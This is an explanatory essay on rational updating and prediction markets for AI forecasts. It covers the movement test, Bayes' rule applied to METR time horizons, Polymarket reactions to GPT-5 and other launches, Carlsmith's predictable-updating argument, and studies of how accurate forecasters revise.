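There is also a limit on how often a well-founded probability can make a big climb. Let *p* be the starting value, *x* a higher value and *r* the chance of ever reaching *x*. Whenever the probability reaches *x*, the event goes on to happen in a fraction *x* of cases. The chance of reaching *x* and then seeing the event happen is therefore *rx*, which can't be more than the original chance *p*:

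*r* ≤ *p*/*x*

A probability of 0.10 can rise to 0.50 at most one time in five. For falls, the same argument applies to the probability that the event doesn't happen, so the chance of dropping from *p* to a lower value *y* is at most (1 − *p*)/(1 − *y*).

A single climb from 10 to 50 cents is therefore not surprising. If 35 out of 100 independent contracts made that climb, luck would be a poor explanation, because the expected number is at most 20, with a standard deviation of about 4. But the early prices might be wrong rather than the later ones, since contracts priced too low at 10 cents would also reach 50 too often.

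### Movement and uncertainty

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) uses the martingale property to test whole paths of beliefs. The idea is that people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be learning something and becoming more certain. If *p* is the probability of the outcome, uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50 per cent and zero when the outcome is known, and movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. Under the martingale property, expected movement must equal the expected fall in uncertainty.

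The proof takes one line. For a single step from *p* to *p*′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

The average of *p*′ is *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. This holds for every step and so for the whole path.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25 per cent, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50 per cent and then moves to 0 or 100 per cent, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the initial uncertainty.

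Now take a contract that goes from 30 cents to 60, back to 30 and then to 10.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| 0.60 to 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.30 to 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The price moved nearly twice as much as would be expected, on average, from the fall in uncertainty. But if the contract now pays nothing, the last step adds 0.01 to the movement and 0.09 to the fall in uncertainty, bringing the totals to 0.23 and 0.21, which are almost equal.

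Well-informed traders could easily produce this path. Suppose good and bad news were equally likely at each step. The first news would move the price from 30 cents to 60 or zero, the second from 60 to 90 or 30, and the third from 30 to 50 or 10. The price would follow exactly this path one time in eight.

A price path must be much more volatile than this to show that something is wrong. For a contract that starts at 50 cents, expected movement up to settlement is 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound lets us reject a single path as irrational only if its movement exceeds 5, and a more complicated proof lowers the cutoff to 2.07. Based on simulations, they believe the true cutoff is closer to 1.31, which a price would pass after nine swings of 40 cents. We can never reject a single path for moving too little.

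The test becomes useful when applied to many contracts together. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only for data with a total movement of at least 3. That takes about 12 contracts starting at 50 cents, or more than 60 starting at 5 cents. A full year of monthly markets on the best AI model would barely be enough, even if one company's contract started each month at around 50 cents.

Forecasts of dates or scores are harder to test for overreaction than probabilities are. Augenblick and Rabin show that even wild swings in a series of expected values can be rational if the possible outcomes are spread widely enough. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, but the arrival date of AGI has no such limits, so large swings in Metaculus's date for general AI don't prove that its users overreact.

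### What the test finds in real data

Augenblick and Rabin first applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20 per cent more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved their probabilities a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so excess movement seems to be a personal habit.

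They then examined prices for sporting events on Betfair, a large betting exchange. After they filtered out rapid changes that looked like noise from individual transactions, movement roughly equaled uncertainty reduction. During baseball games, an algorithm's estimates of who would win moved slightly too little.

These results seem to favour markets over individual forecasters, at least on sport, though an average can hide opposite errors. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence.

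In the simplest part of their experiment, 500 people considered two equally likely possibilities and then saw one signal of known reliability. If the signal was right 55 per cent of the time, they should have raised their estimate for the possibility it favoured from 50 to 55 per cent. Participants moved too far when the signal was right less than 60 per cent of the time, and not far enough when it was right at least two-thirds of the time. The switch came at about 64 per cent, a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

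The fitted curve gives a sense of the size. With *L* as the true likelihood ratio, above 1, and natural logarithms, people behaved on average as if the ratio were *L*′, where

log *L*′ = 0.88 × (log *L*)^0.76

Participants treated a ratio of 1.1 as about 1.16, and a ratio of 9 as only about 5. Those with more practice made smaller errors in both directions.

Augenblick and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in more than 20,000 sporting events and in 955 expiry dates for options on the S&P 500. They couldn't observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used time to settlement instead. Today's news is usually weak evidence of where the index will be in three months, but strong evidence of where it will be tomorrow. Prices moved more than uncertainty fell when settlement was far off, and this pattern weakened or reversed close to settlement. For the options, the change came within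 about two weeks of expiry.

If AI contracts behave the same way, a cryptic post from an executive will move a contract too much when the deadline is months away, and a decisive leaderboard result will move it too little in the last few days. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, prices move too little because traders have limited budgets, so the model fits only the underreaction near the deadline. But the time left is only a rough proxy for the strength of news, since a major launch can be strong evidence months before a deadline. Option prices also reflect investors' dislike of risk, not just their beliefs.

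### Checks on a real price

A price move is easier to trust if it came shortly after a public event that bears on the resolution rule. In April 2026, traders on Polymarket were betting on when OpenAI would release GPT-5.5. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that the price for a release by 23 April rose from 64 to 93 cents within a week, after a leak about the model from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The leak was an obvious reason to expect a release.

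However, AI companies make news almost every day, so a commentator can nearly always find a headline to explain a price move afterwards. Even a real cause may be too weak to justify the size of the move. Checking for a public cause can also lead readers to dismiss an insider's trades, which have no public cause but may reflect the best information in the market.

Readers can also check a price move against the prices of linked contracts. The price for a GPT-5.5 release by 30 April rose from 89 to 98.9 cents over the same period. It stayed above the price for a release by 23 April, as it should, because any release by the earlier date also counts for the later one. If the earlier contract had jumped to 93 cents while the later one stayed at 89, at least one of the prices would have been wrong.

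Agreement between contracts is weaker evidence of new information than it seems, because one exciting story can raise all their prices. Prices on different platforms aren't independent either. If the same contract is cheaper on Kalshi than on Polymarket, traders can buy it on Kalshi and sell it on Polymarket until the gap closes.

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that prices on Polymarket and Kalshi tracked each other closely before the 2024 American presidential election. But Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 59.5 per cent, 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's. During this period, one trader with several accounts reportedly built a position of more than $30 million on Trump. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the gap he caused, but a gap like this can reveal buying pressure that wouldn't be visible from one platform's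 prices alone.

A reversal doesn't prove that a story drove the original price move. Shiller's account suggests that story-driven moves will reverse as the stories fade, but well-founded moves can reverse too. If a contract rises from 30 to 60 cents on good evidence, the chance that it will fall back to 30 at some point could be as high as 0.40/0.70, or 57 per cent. New facts may also have arrived in the meantime. A price that doesn't reverse isn't necessarily right, because a popular story about AGI can last for years, and a contract that expires in 2030 provides no early check on the price.

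The movement test checks for such mistakes across many contracts, but small bounces in the price can distort it. If a contract flips between 30 and 34 cents a hundred times because buyers and sellers take turns accepting offers, it gains 0.16 of movement without any news. That is most of the 0.21 expected over the whole life of a 30-cent contract. Using daily midpoints removes much of this noise. The formula also gives zero for any step from 50 per cent, so if a story always lifted prices from 50 to 75 cents, the test would miss the mistake during that rise.

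Forecasts that nobody trades can show whether a market price has diverged from other estimates, but the forecasts can also be the ones that are wrong. In the 2024 election, the probability of a Trump victory in the Silver Bulletin forecasting model drifted up for two weeks and then back down, while no market price or rival model did the same. The model was built to assume that Kamala Harris's polls would improve after her party's convention, so when they stayed flat, it raised Trump's probability. People forecasting AI progress may also read the same excited posts as traders or copy the market price, so their agreement with the market isn't always independent evidence.

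### The best-model market and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after months of anticipation. The night before, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted a picture from a *Star Wars* film, which got almost six million views. Fortune's *GPT-5 is finally here* (2025) said on launch day that it would become clear in "the days and weeks ahead" whether the model put OpenAI back on top.

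Traders on Polymarket changed their minds much faster. Gary Marcus, in *GPT-5*, reports that OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August dropped from 75 to 14 per cent in an hour. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised large language models, took this as a sign of how much the launch had disappointed people. A reader quoted in a copy of a Hacker News discussion, *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*, estimated from a chart that Google's chance rose from roughly 25 to 80 per cent.

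A thin order book can't explain a change this large. Struct's *Will Google have the top AI model on August 31* lists $2 million of trading by 3,554 traders in the Google contract alone, though these figures cover the contract's whole duration, not just that hour.

The size of the fall isn't suspicious in itself, because a well-founded probability of 75 per cent has up to a 29 per cent chance (0.25/0.86) of dropping to 14 per cent. Suppose traders had expected the price to go to 95 cents if the launch went well and to 14 if it didn't. A starting price of 75 cents would then imply a 25 per cent chance of the bad result. The price movement would be much larger than the reduction in uncertainty after the bad result and smaller after the good one, so movement and uncertainty reduction would be equal on average.

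The resolution rule for August used the Arena's scores with style control off. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led GPT-5 on those scores, 1,471 to 1,462, according to the Hacker News discussion. But the Arena's announcement put GPT-5 first for text. Zvi's *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025) explains that the site showed scores with style control on by default. Google would also have won a tie, because the rule broke ties alphabetically.

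A gap of 9 points means that visitors would prefer Gemini's answer about 51 per cent of the time. This small difference moved the price by about 60 cents because the contract pays nothing for second place. The new price was also reasonable. A new model's score can easily shift as more votes come in. If the final gap was equally likely to be larger or smaller than 9 points, and typically differed from 9 by about 8, GPT-5 would have had a 14 per cent chance of catching up.

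The price could have fallen because traders learned something about GPT-5 or because they learned about the rule. Zvi argues that the rule was already in place when OpenAI was the favourite, so traders must have expected GPT-5 to lead even with style control off, and it fell short of expectations when it didn't. This is a good argument if the traders had read the rule. Those who had read only the market's title might have expected the default ranking to count, in which case part of the fall came from their learning about the rule.

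At least one observer, who wrote the article behind the Hacker News discussion, misunderstood the rule. He first took Google's rise as a sign that traders expected Gemini 3 in August. When a reader corrected him, he replied that GPT-5 was surely ahead with style control off, and the same reader had to point him to the scores. He may not have been trading, so his mistake doesn't show how common the confusion was among traders.

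Polymarket listed two contracts for 30 September 2025 that differed only in style control, and comparing their prices could have separated the explanations. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September* has style control on, and Struct's *Will Meta have the top AI model on September 30* has it off. If OpenAI's price had fallen in both versions after a launch, traders would probably have learned something about the model. A fall only in the version with style control off would have suggested that traders were reacting to the contract's rules, or that voters liked the model's answers only after the adjustment for style.

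Either way, traders learned about one leaderboard and very little about capability in general. The other launch results that Zvi collected were mixed. GPT-5 set a record of 24.8 per cent on FrontierMath but scored 9.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 15.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4. Nvidia's shares hardly reacted. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* described the model as a consolidation of features developed since GPT-4, though it led a new benchmark of long text-based games.

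In an untraded forecast in *GPT-5*, Peter Wildeford predicted that METR would measure a time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, with a 90 per cent range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Wildeford concluded that AI was progressing as fast as he had thought, and left his median date for AGI at 2033. A reader who treated OpenAI's 61-cent fall as a measure of AI progress would instead have concluded that progress was much slower than expected.

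The story that GPT-5 was a disappointment still had consequences. *OpenAI's Waterloo*, a later post by Marcus, describes a "narrative flip" in CNN, Futurism and other outlets, and says that his own essay had more than 163,000 views. That essay cited the fall on Polymarket as evidence of disappointment. Most of this coverage came after the price had moved, so it can't have caused the original fall, but the fall helped to spread the story.

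The reaction on social media during the launch is harder to rule out as a cause. If OpenAI's price collapsed before the Arena published GPT-5's score, traders were probably responding to the presentation and to each other. If it collapsed afterwards, the score is enough to explain the fall. To tell which happened, we would need to know when each trade was made and when the score with style control off first became visible. Marcus's figures cover an hour, which is too long to show the order of events.

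### Traders who may have known the date

Traders had also bet on when GPT-5 would launch. Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week* put the chance of a release by 10 August at 75 per cent. It gave public reasons for the rise, including leaks and a podcast appearance by Altman, but also mentioned speculation that insiders were making large purchases from new accounts. Such speculation can itself become a story that moves the price. If traders copy any large new account because they think it belongs to an employee, someone with no information can start a rally.

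Four months later the suspicions were more specific. The Information reported that a handful of Polymarket accounts had bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000.

The four winning accounts all won because of the same event, so their wins are not independent evidence of inside knowledge. If they bought the contract at 30 cents and that price was well founded, there was a 30 per cent chance that all four would win without inside knowledge. A long record of wins across unrelated releases would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of winning ten independent bets at 30 cents each is about 6 in a million. Even so, if all 2.48 million accounts in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data made ten such bets, about 15 would win them all by luck.

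An investigator who knows who owns the accounts would read the same facts differently. Fortune reported in May 2026 that federal prosecutors had charged a Google engineer with using his employer's confidential data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. These are allegations, and the data may not have concerned AI models. But the case makes it much harder to dismiss private information as a cause of unexplained price moves in contracts on technology companies.

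Astral Codex Ten's argument that insiders make prices more accurate depends on how much those insiders trade. An insider who wants to avoid attention has a reason to place small bets, which barely move the price of a heavily traded contract. The insider then takes money from other traders without giving readers much information. In a thinly traded contract, the same bets could reveal a release date days in advance, but a reader would have trouble distinguishing them from noise.

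Trading on private information may also become rarer. The Information reported that more companies were making sure their rules against trading on confidential information covered prediction markets, and Fortune reported in August 2026 that Kalshi was cracking down on insider trading. If these measures work, a sudden price rise with no public cause will be weaker evidence that someone is trading on private information.

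### Anthropic's valuation in March 2026

A smaller case shows that the checks can give conflicting results. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the price of a Polymarket contract on the company reaching a valuation of at least $500 billion in 2026 fell from 90 to 76 cents, then recovered to 83. Astral Codex Ten compared it with a contract on Ventuals, where traders bet on the size of the valuation itself. The implied valuation there fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and returned to $550 billion within a day or two.

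The fall had a dated cause that clearly mattered to the company, and both markets moved in the same direction. A well-founded price of 90 cents has up to a 42 per cent chance (0.10/0.24) of falling to 76 cents, so a drop of this size was not unusual. Polymarket's price recovered half of its loss, so traders may have briefly overreacted.

But new information had also come out by then. The defence secretary's first statement implied that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, which could have cut the company off from the data centres it needs. Anthropic replied that the designation would affect only work on military contracts, and most lawyers who commented agreed. Traders put the chance that the designation would survive at 28 per cent. This good news would have raised the price even if the original fall had been exactly right.

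The price move looks worse on the movement test. Movement was 0.14² + 0.07², or about 0.025, while uncertainty rose by 0.051, from 0.090 to 0.141. But any favourite that runs into trouble will look like this for a while, because uncertainty rises as its price moves towards 50 cents.

The two markets also seemed to disagree when Ventuals implied a value of $475 billion and Polymarket still gave a 76 per cent chance of at least $500 billion. This may be partly because Ventuals' contract tracks the value at the stock market listing, while Polymarket's depends on whether the company reaches the threshold in 2026. A company worth $475 billion in March had ten months left to gain 5 per cent. Traders most likely responded to real news and then to better news, perhaps with some panic in between, but three prices aren't enough to tell how much panic there was.

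## How much to change a forecast on AI news

Even when a piece of news is genuine, a forecaster still has to decide how far to move. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, as long as she can say how likely the news was under each possibility she is considering:

odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that a hypothesis is true divided by the chance that its rival is true. The rule comes from multiplying the chance of each hypothesis by the chance of the news if that hypothesis is true, then dividing one product by the other.

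### One model release and two hypotheses

In May 2026 the record for METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was 3.1 hours. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had estimated a month earlier that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that it is still doubling every four months and a 40 per cent chance that it has slowed to doubling every eight. METR tests a new model in January 2027. She expects a horizon of 12.4 hours (two doublings since May) if the pace has held, and 6.2 hours (one doubling) if it has slowed.

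METR's measurements are noisy. Its interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. If that is a 95 per cent interval, the typical error is about one doubling in either direction. With normally distributed errors of that size, a result of *x* doublings since May has a likelihood ratio of e^(*x* − 1.5) in favour of the pace having held. Her starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5.

| Measured horizon | Doublings since May | Likelihood ratio | Her new chance that the pace has held |
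|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 hours | 1 | 0.61 | 48% |
| 8.8 hours | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 12.4 hours | 2 | 1.65 | 71% |
| 17.5 hours | 2.5 | 2.7 | 80% |

A result exactly on the fast trend raises her confidence by only 11 points, because a slower trend could easily have produced it too. If METR's typical error were half a doubling, the same result would have a ratio of 7.4 and raise her confidence to 92 per cent. The ratio of 1.65 is in the range where people in Augenblick and colleagues' experiment tended to overreact.

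The launch itself should barely change her forecast, however much coverage it gets, because she expected it either way. She might have thought that a new flagship model by January was 99 per cent likely if the pace held and 97 per cent likely if it slowed. The likelihood ratio is then 0.99/0.97, or 1.02, which raises her forecast from 60 per cent to 60.5.

Most people want a forecast of a milestone rather than a judgement about the trend. Suppose she gives an 80 per cent chance that the horizon will reach 40 hours, a working week, by the end of 2027 if the pace holds, and 20 per cent if it has slowed. She starts with a 60 per cent chance that the pace holds, so her overall forecast is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20, or 56 per cent. The 12.4-hour result raises it by 7 points, to 63 per cent.

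The answer also depends on which hypotheses she listed. If she had considered a speedup to a doubling every two months, she would have expected nearly 50 hours under that hypothesis. A result of 12.4 hours would be strong evidence against it, so the same measurement could lower her forecast for the milestone.

### Why the expected changes cancel out

Before METR publishes a result, a forecaster can work out what probability she would assign after each possible result. The average of those probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, has to equal her current probability. This is the martingale property applied to a single piece of news. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, points out that this property constrains the size of each change as well as its direction.

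Suppose she asks only whether the new model will exceed four hours. With the same measurement error, the chance that it will is about 95 per cent if the pace has held and 74 per cent if it has slowed, so her overall chance is 87 per cent. Her probability that the pace has held rises from 60 to 66 per cent if the model exceeds four hours and falls to 22 per cent if it doesn't. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 0.87 × 66 + 0.13 × 22, or about 60 per cent, which is her original probability.

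So she has about a seven in eight chance of becoming six points more confident. She can't add those points in advance, because the small chance of a large fall balances them. By the same rule, the absence of news can also be evidence. If a result over four hours would have raised her confidence, a result under four hours must lower it, and she can't explain the bad result away afterwards.

### Carlsmith's argument

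Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes a pattern he had noticed in other people and in himself. When a laboratory releases a better model, many people who try it become much more worried about an AI catastrophe. That is reasonable if the model surprised them. But if they already expected models this good, they had most of the information before the release and should have been worried then.

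In his example, someone is 80 per cent sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She thinks a catastrophe is 50 per cent likely if it is, and 10 per cent if it isn't. Before anyone has seen GPT-6, her overall probability should be 42 per cent (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10).

The mistake he has in mind comes from imagining the future model too faintly. From a distance, she might guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would make catastrophe only 20 per cent likely, which gives an overall figure of 18 per cent. When the model arrives as expected, she finds that she actually believes 50. Someone could have made money from her. She would have agreed in advance to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to go through only if GPT-6 was scary smart. She thought the ticket would be worth $20 to her by then, but it turns out to be worth $50. (Carlsmith sets aside the problem of collecting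 on such a bet.)

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65 per cent. These numbers implied a risk of about 8 per cent if the technology arrived. He realised this was too low, because he expected to be much more frightened than that if such a system existed, and he soon more than doubled his original 5 per cent estimate.

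The argument also applies to people who are waiting for a respectable source to take a claim seriously. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of a catastrophe below 0.1 per cent, but would raise it above 1 per cent if a leading journal published the case for it. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of such a paper appearing, her estimate should already be above 0.1 per cent. Likewise, anyone who expects next year's models to convince her that AGI is close should already forecast an earlier date.

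### Objections to moving early

Carlsmith argues that a good forecaster can sometimes predict which way her forecast will move, although people often take this to mean that she never can. The four-hour example shows why, and he borrows another from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after a mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8 per cent. Most likely there will be no sign, and your risk will rise to 10 per cent, even though you will probably survive.

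Some views on AI resemble this. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and carries a small risk should expect to grow more worried as the years pass and AGI stays on course. But the waterfall example supports a rise of two points, not a jump to 50 per cent at the missing sign, unless something else about the river was surprising.

It is less clear whether people should trust their future selves. Someone with a fear of flying knows she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today because of that. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self about AI because he will have seen more by then. Whether to trust a later self is a judgement about the forecaster that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

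Conservation of expected evidence is a theorem, but it assumes that a forecaster has already thought through everything she knows, and nobody has. Carlsmith imagines a woman whose friend keeps asking her for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10^50, then one in 10^40. According to the theorem, she should have been almost certain that she would never raise her number that far. Yet she raised it without learning anything new, because her original number was careless. In such cases Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and moving to the better number, without adjusting it towards the old one for the sake of consistency.

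This happens to serious forecasters too. One of them, commenting on LessWrong's copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), says that his dates for AI milestones had moved slightly later, mostly because he had thought more carefully about them. The exception is easy to abuse, though, since anyone who changes a forecast out of fear can claim to have reconsidered it.

The rule does make repeated large swings in a forecast unlikely. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculates that a forecaster at 20 per cent has at most a 2/3 chance of ever reaching 30 per cent, and from there at most a 7/8 chance of returning to 20. Ten such round trips should happen less than 0.5 per cent of the time. Carlsmith says his own worry varies from day to day, and cites Grace's suggestion that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, the average of several days' forecasts is probably better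 than today's forecast alone.

Another commenter objects that a long run of revisions in one direction doesn't prove irrationality, and cites interest rate forecasts. Forecasters can't immediately tell a lasting change from a temporary one, so they are slow to recognize it. In hindsight their revisions go in the same direction, but nobody could have known which direction beforehand. There is only one history of AI to learn from, so forecasters who have moved their dates earlier for five years may have been slow to update, or they may have started with a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong.

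### When time passes and nothing happens

The probability that an event happens by a fixed deadline should usually fall a little each day the event doesn't happen, and a forecast of the event's date should move later. If the chance of the event is the same every month, the median wait never changes. A forecaster whose median is 20 months away will still say 20 months a year from now if the event still hasn't happened, so her median date moves one month later each month without any bad news.

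How fast the median date slips depends on the shape of the forecast. If she thinks the event is certain to happen within the next 40 months and equally likely at any time in that period, her median also starts 20 months away. After 11 quiet months, 29 months remain and the median is 14.5 months away, so her date has slipped by only 5.5 months.

If a forecaster doesn't know how likely an event is each year, each year without it moves her predicted date back by more than a year. Suppose she thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 50 per cent or 10 per cent. Her forecast for the coming year is then 30 per cent. A year without the event is 1.8 times as likely under the 10 per cent rate as under the 50 per cent rate. If the event doesn't happen that year and she learns nothing else, her confidence in the higher rate falls from 50 to 36 per cent, and her forecast for the following year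 is 24 per cent.

The absence of an event is much weaker evidence when the event was always unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives an example from the war in Ukraine. Under one theory, each new type of weapon sent there has a 2 per cent chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and under another it has no chance. If the two theories start out equally likely, three new weapons without a strike lower the probability of the first only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. Three AI releases without a disaster would be equally weak evidence that releases are safe.

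### Metaculus's moving date

Metaculus's question on weakly general AI shows how hard this is to apply to a real series.

| Reading | Median date | Wait from the reading |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 months |
| Late October 2026 | September 2027 | 10 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast date moved 16 months later, even though benchmark scores kept rising. If the chance of the event is the same every month, the median moves one month later for each month that passes without it, which accounts for 11 of the 16 months. The other five correspond to a fall in the yearly chance from about 34 to 28 per cent.

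Uncertainty about the rate could account for much of that fall, as in the example with the quiet year. The October forecast is consistent with this. If the chance were constant each month, the wait until the 75 per cent date would be twice the wait until the median. In October the two waits were about 36 months and 10 months, so forecasters saw a substantial chance that the question would stay open for a long time.

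The question's conditions may also have caused part of the slip. It requires one system to pass four tests, including an Atari game that laboratories have little reason to train on. As models improved and nobody claimed a pass, forecasters may have concluded that the tests remained unpassed because nobody had tried, which higher scores in mathematics or coding don't change. The mix of forecasters may also have shifted, since a handful of returning users can move Metaculus's time-weighted median even if nobody else changes their mind. Some people may have become more pessimistic about AI, perhaps after GPT-5's reception in August 2025.

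By late October the median date was almost a year earlier than in July, although three quiet months should have moved it three months later. This shift may not reflect news, because about a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. If the forecasters who chose those dates expected the judges to backdate the answer, the early median was sensible. If their forecasts were just out of date, they should be dropped, and the median of the remaining probability falls around autumn 2028, close to July's figure. Telling these explanations apart requires following the same users' forecasts over time, not just the medians.

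### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for OpenAI's new model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The model was the same, but the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves, was different. The lower score comes from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different developers. The higher score comes from a harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game.

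Which figure is news depends on the question:

- For a forecast of the best score on the standard harness, only the 62.7 counts. The fair comparison is with the 30.16 per cent that the foundation reported for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July, a gain of about 33 points in six weeks. Comparing July's score with 99.9 would more than double the apparent gain by counting a change of software as progress over time.
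- For a forecast of what customers can do with Astra and good supporting software, the 99.9 is more relevant. The 37-point gap is also informative, because it suggests that memory management was holding the model back more than reasoning was.
- For METR's time horizon, neither score is strong evidence, since software tasks that take a person a working day differ a great deal from small games.
- For Metaculus's question on weakly general AI, both scores make it somewhat more likely that a system could master an unfamiliar Atari game. They don't make it more likely that anyone will run the test under the required conditions.

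The scores aren't two independent successes either, because they come from one model playing the same kind of games.

A similar problem arises with the coverage that follows. Within a day a forecaster might see the score, a dozen headlines and a jump in the price of a related contract. The correct calculation multiplies three ratios:

total ratio = ratio for the score × ratio for the headlines, given the score × ratio for the price jump, given both

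Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 20 per cent chance, and then sees a new benchmark score that is twice as likely if the milestone is going to happen as if it isn't. This likelihood ratio of 2 moves her odds from 1:4 to 2:4, or 33 per cent. Once the score was out, headlines about it were going to appear whether or not the milestone was coming, so their ratio is 1. If the market price also rose because traders were reacting to the same score, the ratio for the price rise is close to 1 too. If some of the traders probably know more than she does, she might use 1.2 instead, which would bring her forecast to 38 per cent. Counting the score, the headlines and the price rise as separate evidence, each with a ratio of 2, would take her to 67 per cent.

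For each new item, a forecaster can ask whether she would have expected it after seeing the earlier ones. If a price rose before a score came out, the rise may have reflected inside knowledge and so added new information. But in that case the score was partly expected, and she should give it less weight when it arrives.

### How accurate forecasters revise

Evidence on good practice comes mostly from the Good Judgment Project's tournament. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast 481 of its questions. On average they made two forecasts per question and moved by 20 percentage points when they revised. The researchers divided them by how often and how far they moved on one set of questions, and then scored them on another set. (The scores here are again half the published ones.)

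| Typical revisions | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.012 | 0.087 | 0.216 |
| Large and frequent | 0.007 | 0.112 | 0.187 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.005 | 0.100 | 0.197 |
| Small and frequent | 0.001 | 0.147 | 0.146 |

Forecasters who made small, frequent revisions did best on every measure. Superforecasters made even smaller and more frequent revisions, with about five forecasts per question and changes of 11 points. Re-entering an unchanged forecast was associated with slightly worse accuracy.

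The study recalculated people's final forecasts as if every revision had been up to 30 per cent smaller or larger. Smaller steps worsened the Brier score by up to 4 per cent, and slightly larger steps improved it by 0.3 per cent, so the results do not support advising everyone to take smaller steps. People who moved in small steps did well mainly because their initial forecasts were good and needed little correction. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else and became more accurate as a question went on.

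An hour of training, which included advice to start from historical base rates, made people's revisions 12 per cent smaller and their forecasts more accurate. So the lesson is to put more work into the first forecast and check it often.

It is uncertain how well this carries over to AI. Atanasov and colleagues warn that small steps may not suit fields where a single event can sharply change the odds, such as sport or drug trials. A model launch can be such an event. A trader who moved her forecast by at most five percentage points when GPT-5's scores appeared would have been badly wrong. Small steps seem better between launches, when there is little to go on except rumours.

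*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) found that the more a question's forecast moved, the worse its Brier score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.262. Surprising events could explain this, since they make a question hard to forecast and also give people good reasons to revise. The correlation therefore doesn't show that following the advice to revise often makes forecasts worse.

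Movement, the squared change in a forecast, is linked to the Brier score by arithmetic. If a well-calibrated forecast stays at 20 per cent and then jumps to the outcome, its movement is 0.64 when the event happens and 0.04 when it doesn't. Those are also its Brier scores before the jump, so the two measures would correlate even if every revision were perfect. A better test would take the same questions and compare people who revised often with people who didn't, as the tournament study did. Grilo also warns that the results vary widely between subjects, so the figure for all questions may not hold for AI.

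A panel's average can barely change even when some members revise their forecasts a lot. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters told the Forecasting Research Institute how important they expected AI to be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Between the two surveys, 15 per cent raised their answer by more than one level and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 levels.

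### A forecast with its reasons attached

The AI Futures Project is unusually open about why its forecasts change. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading laboratory would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

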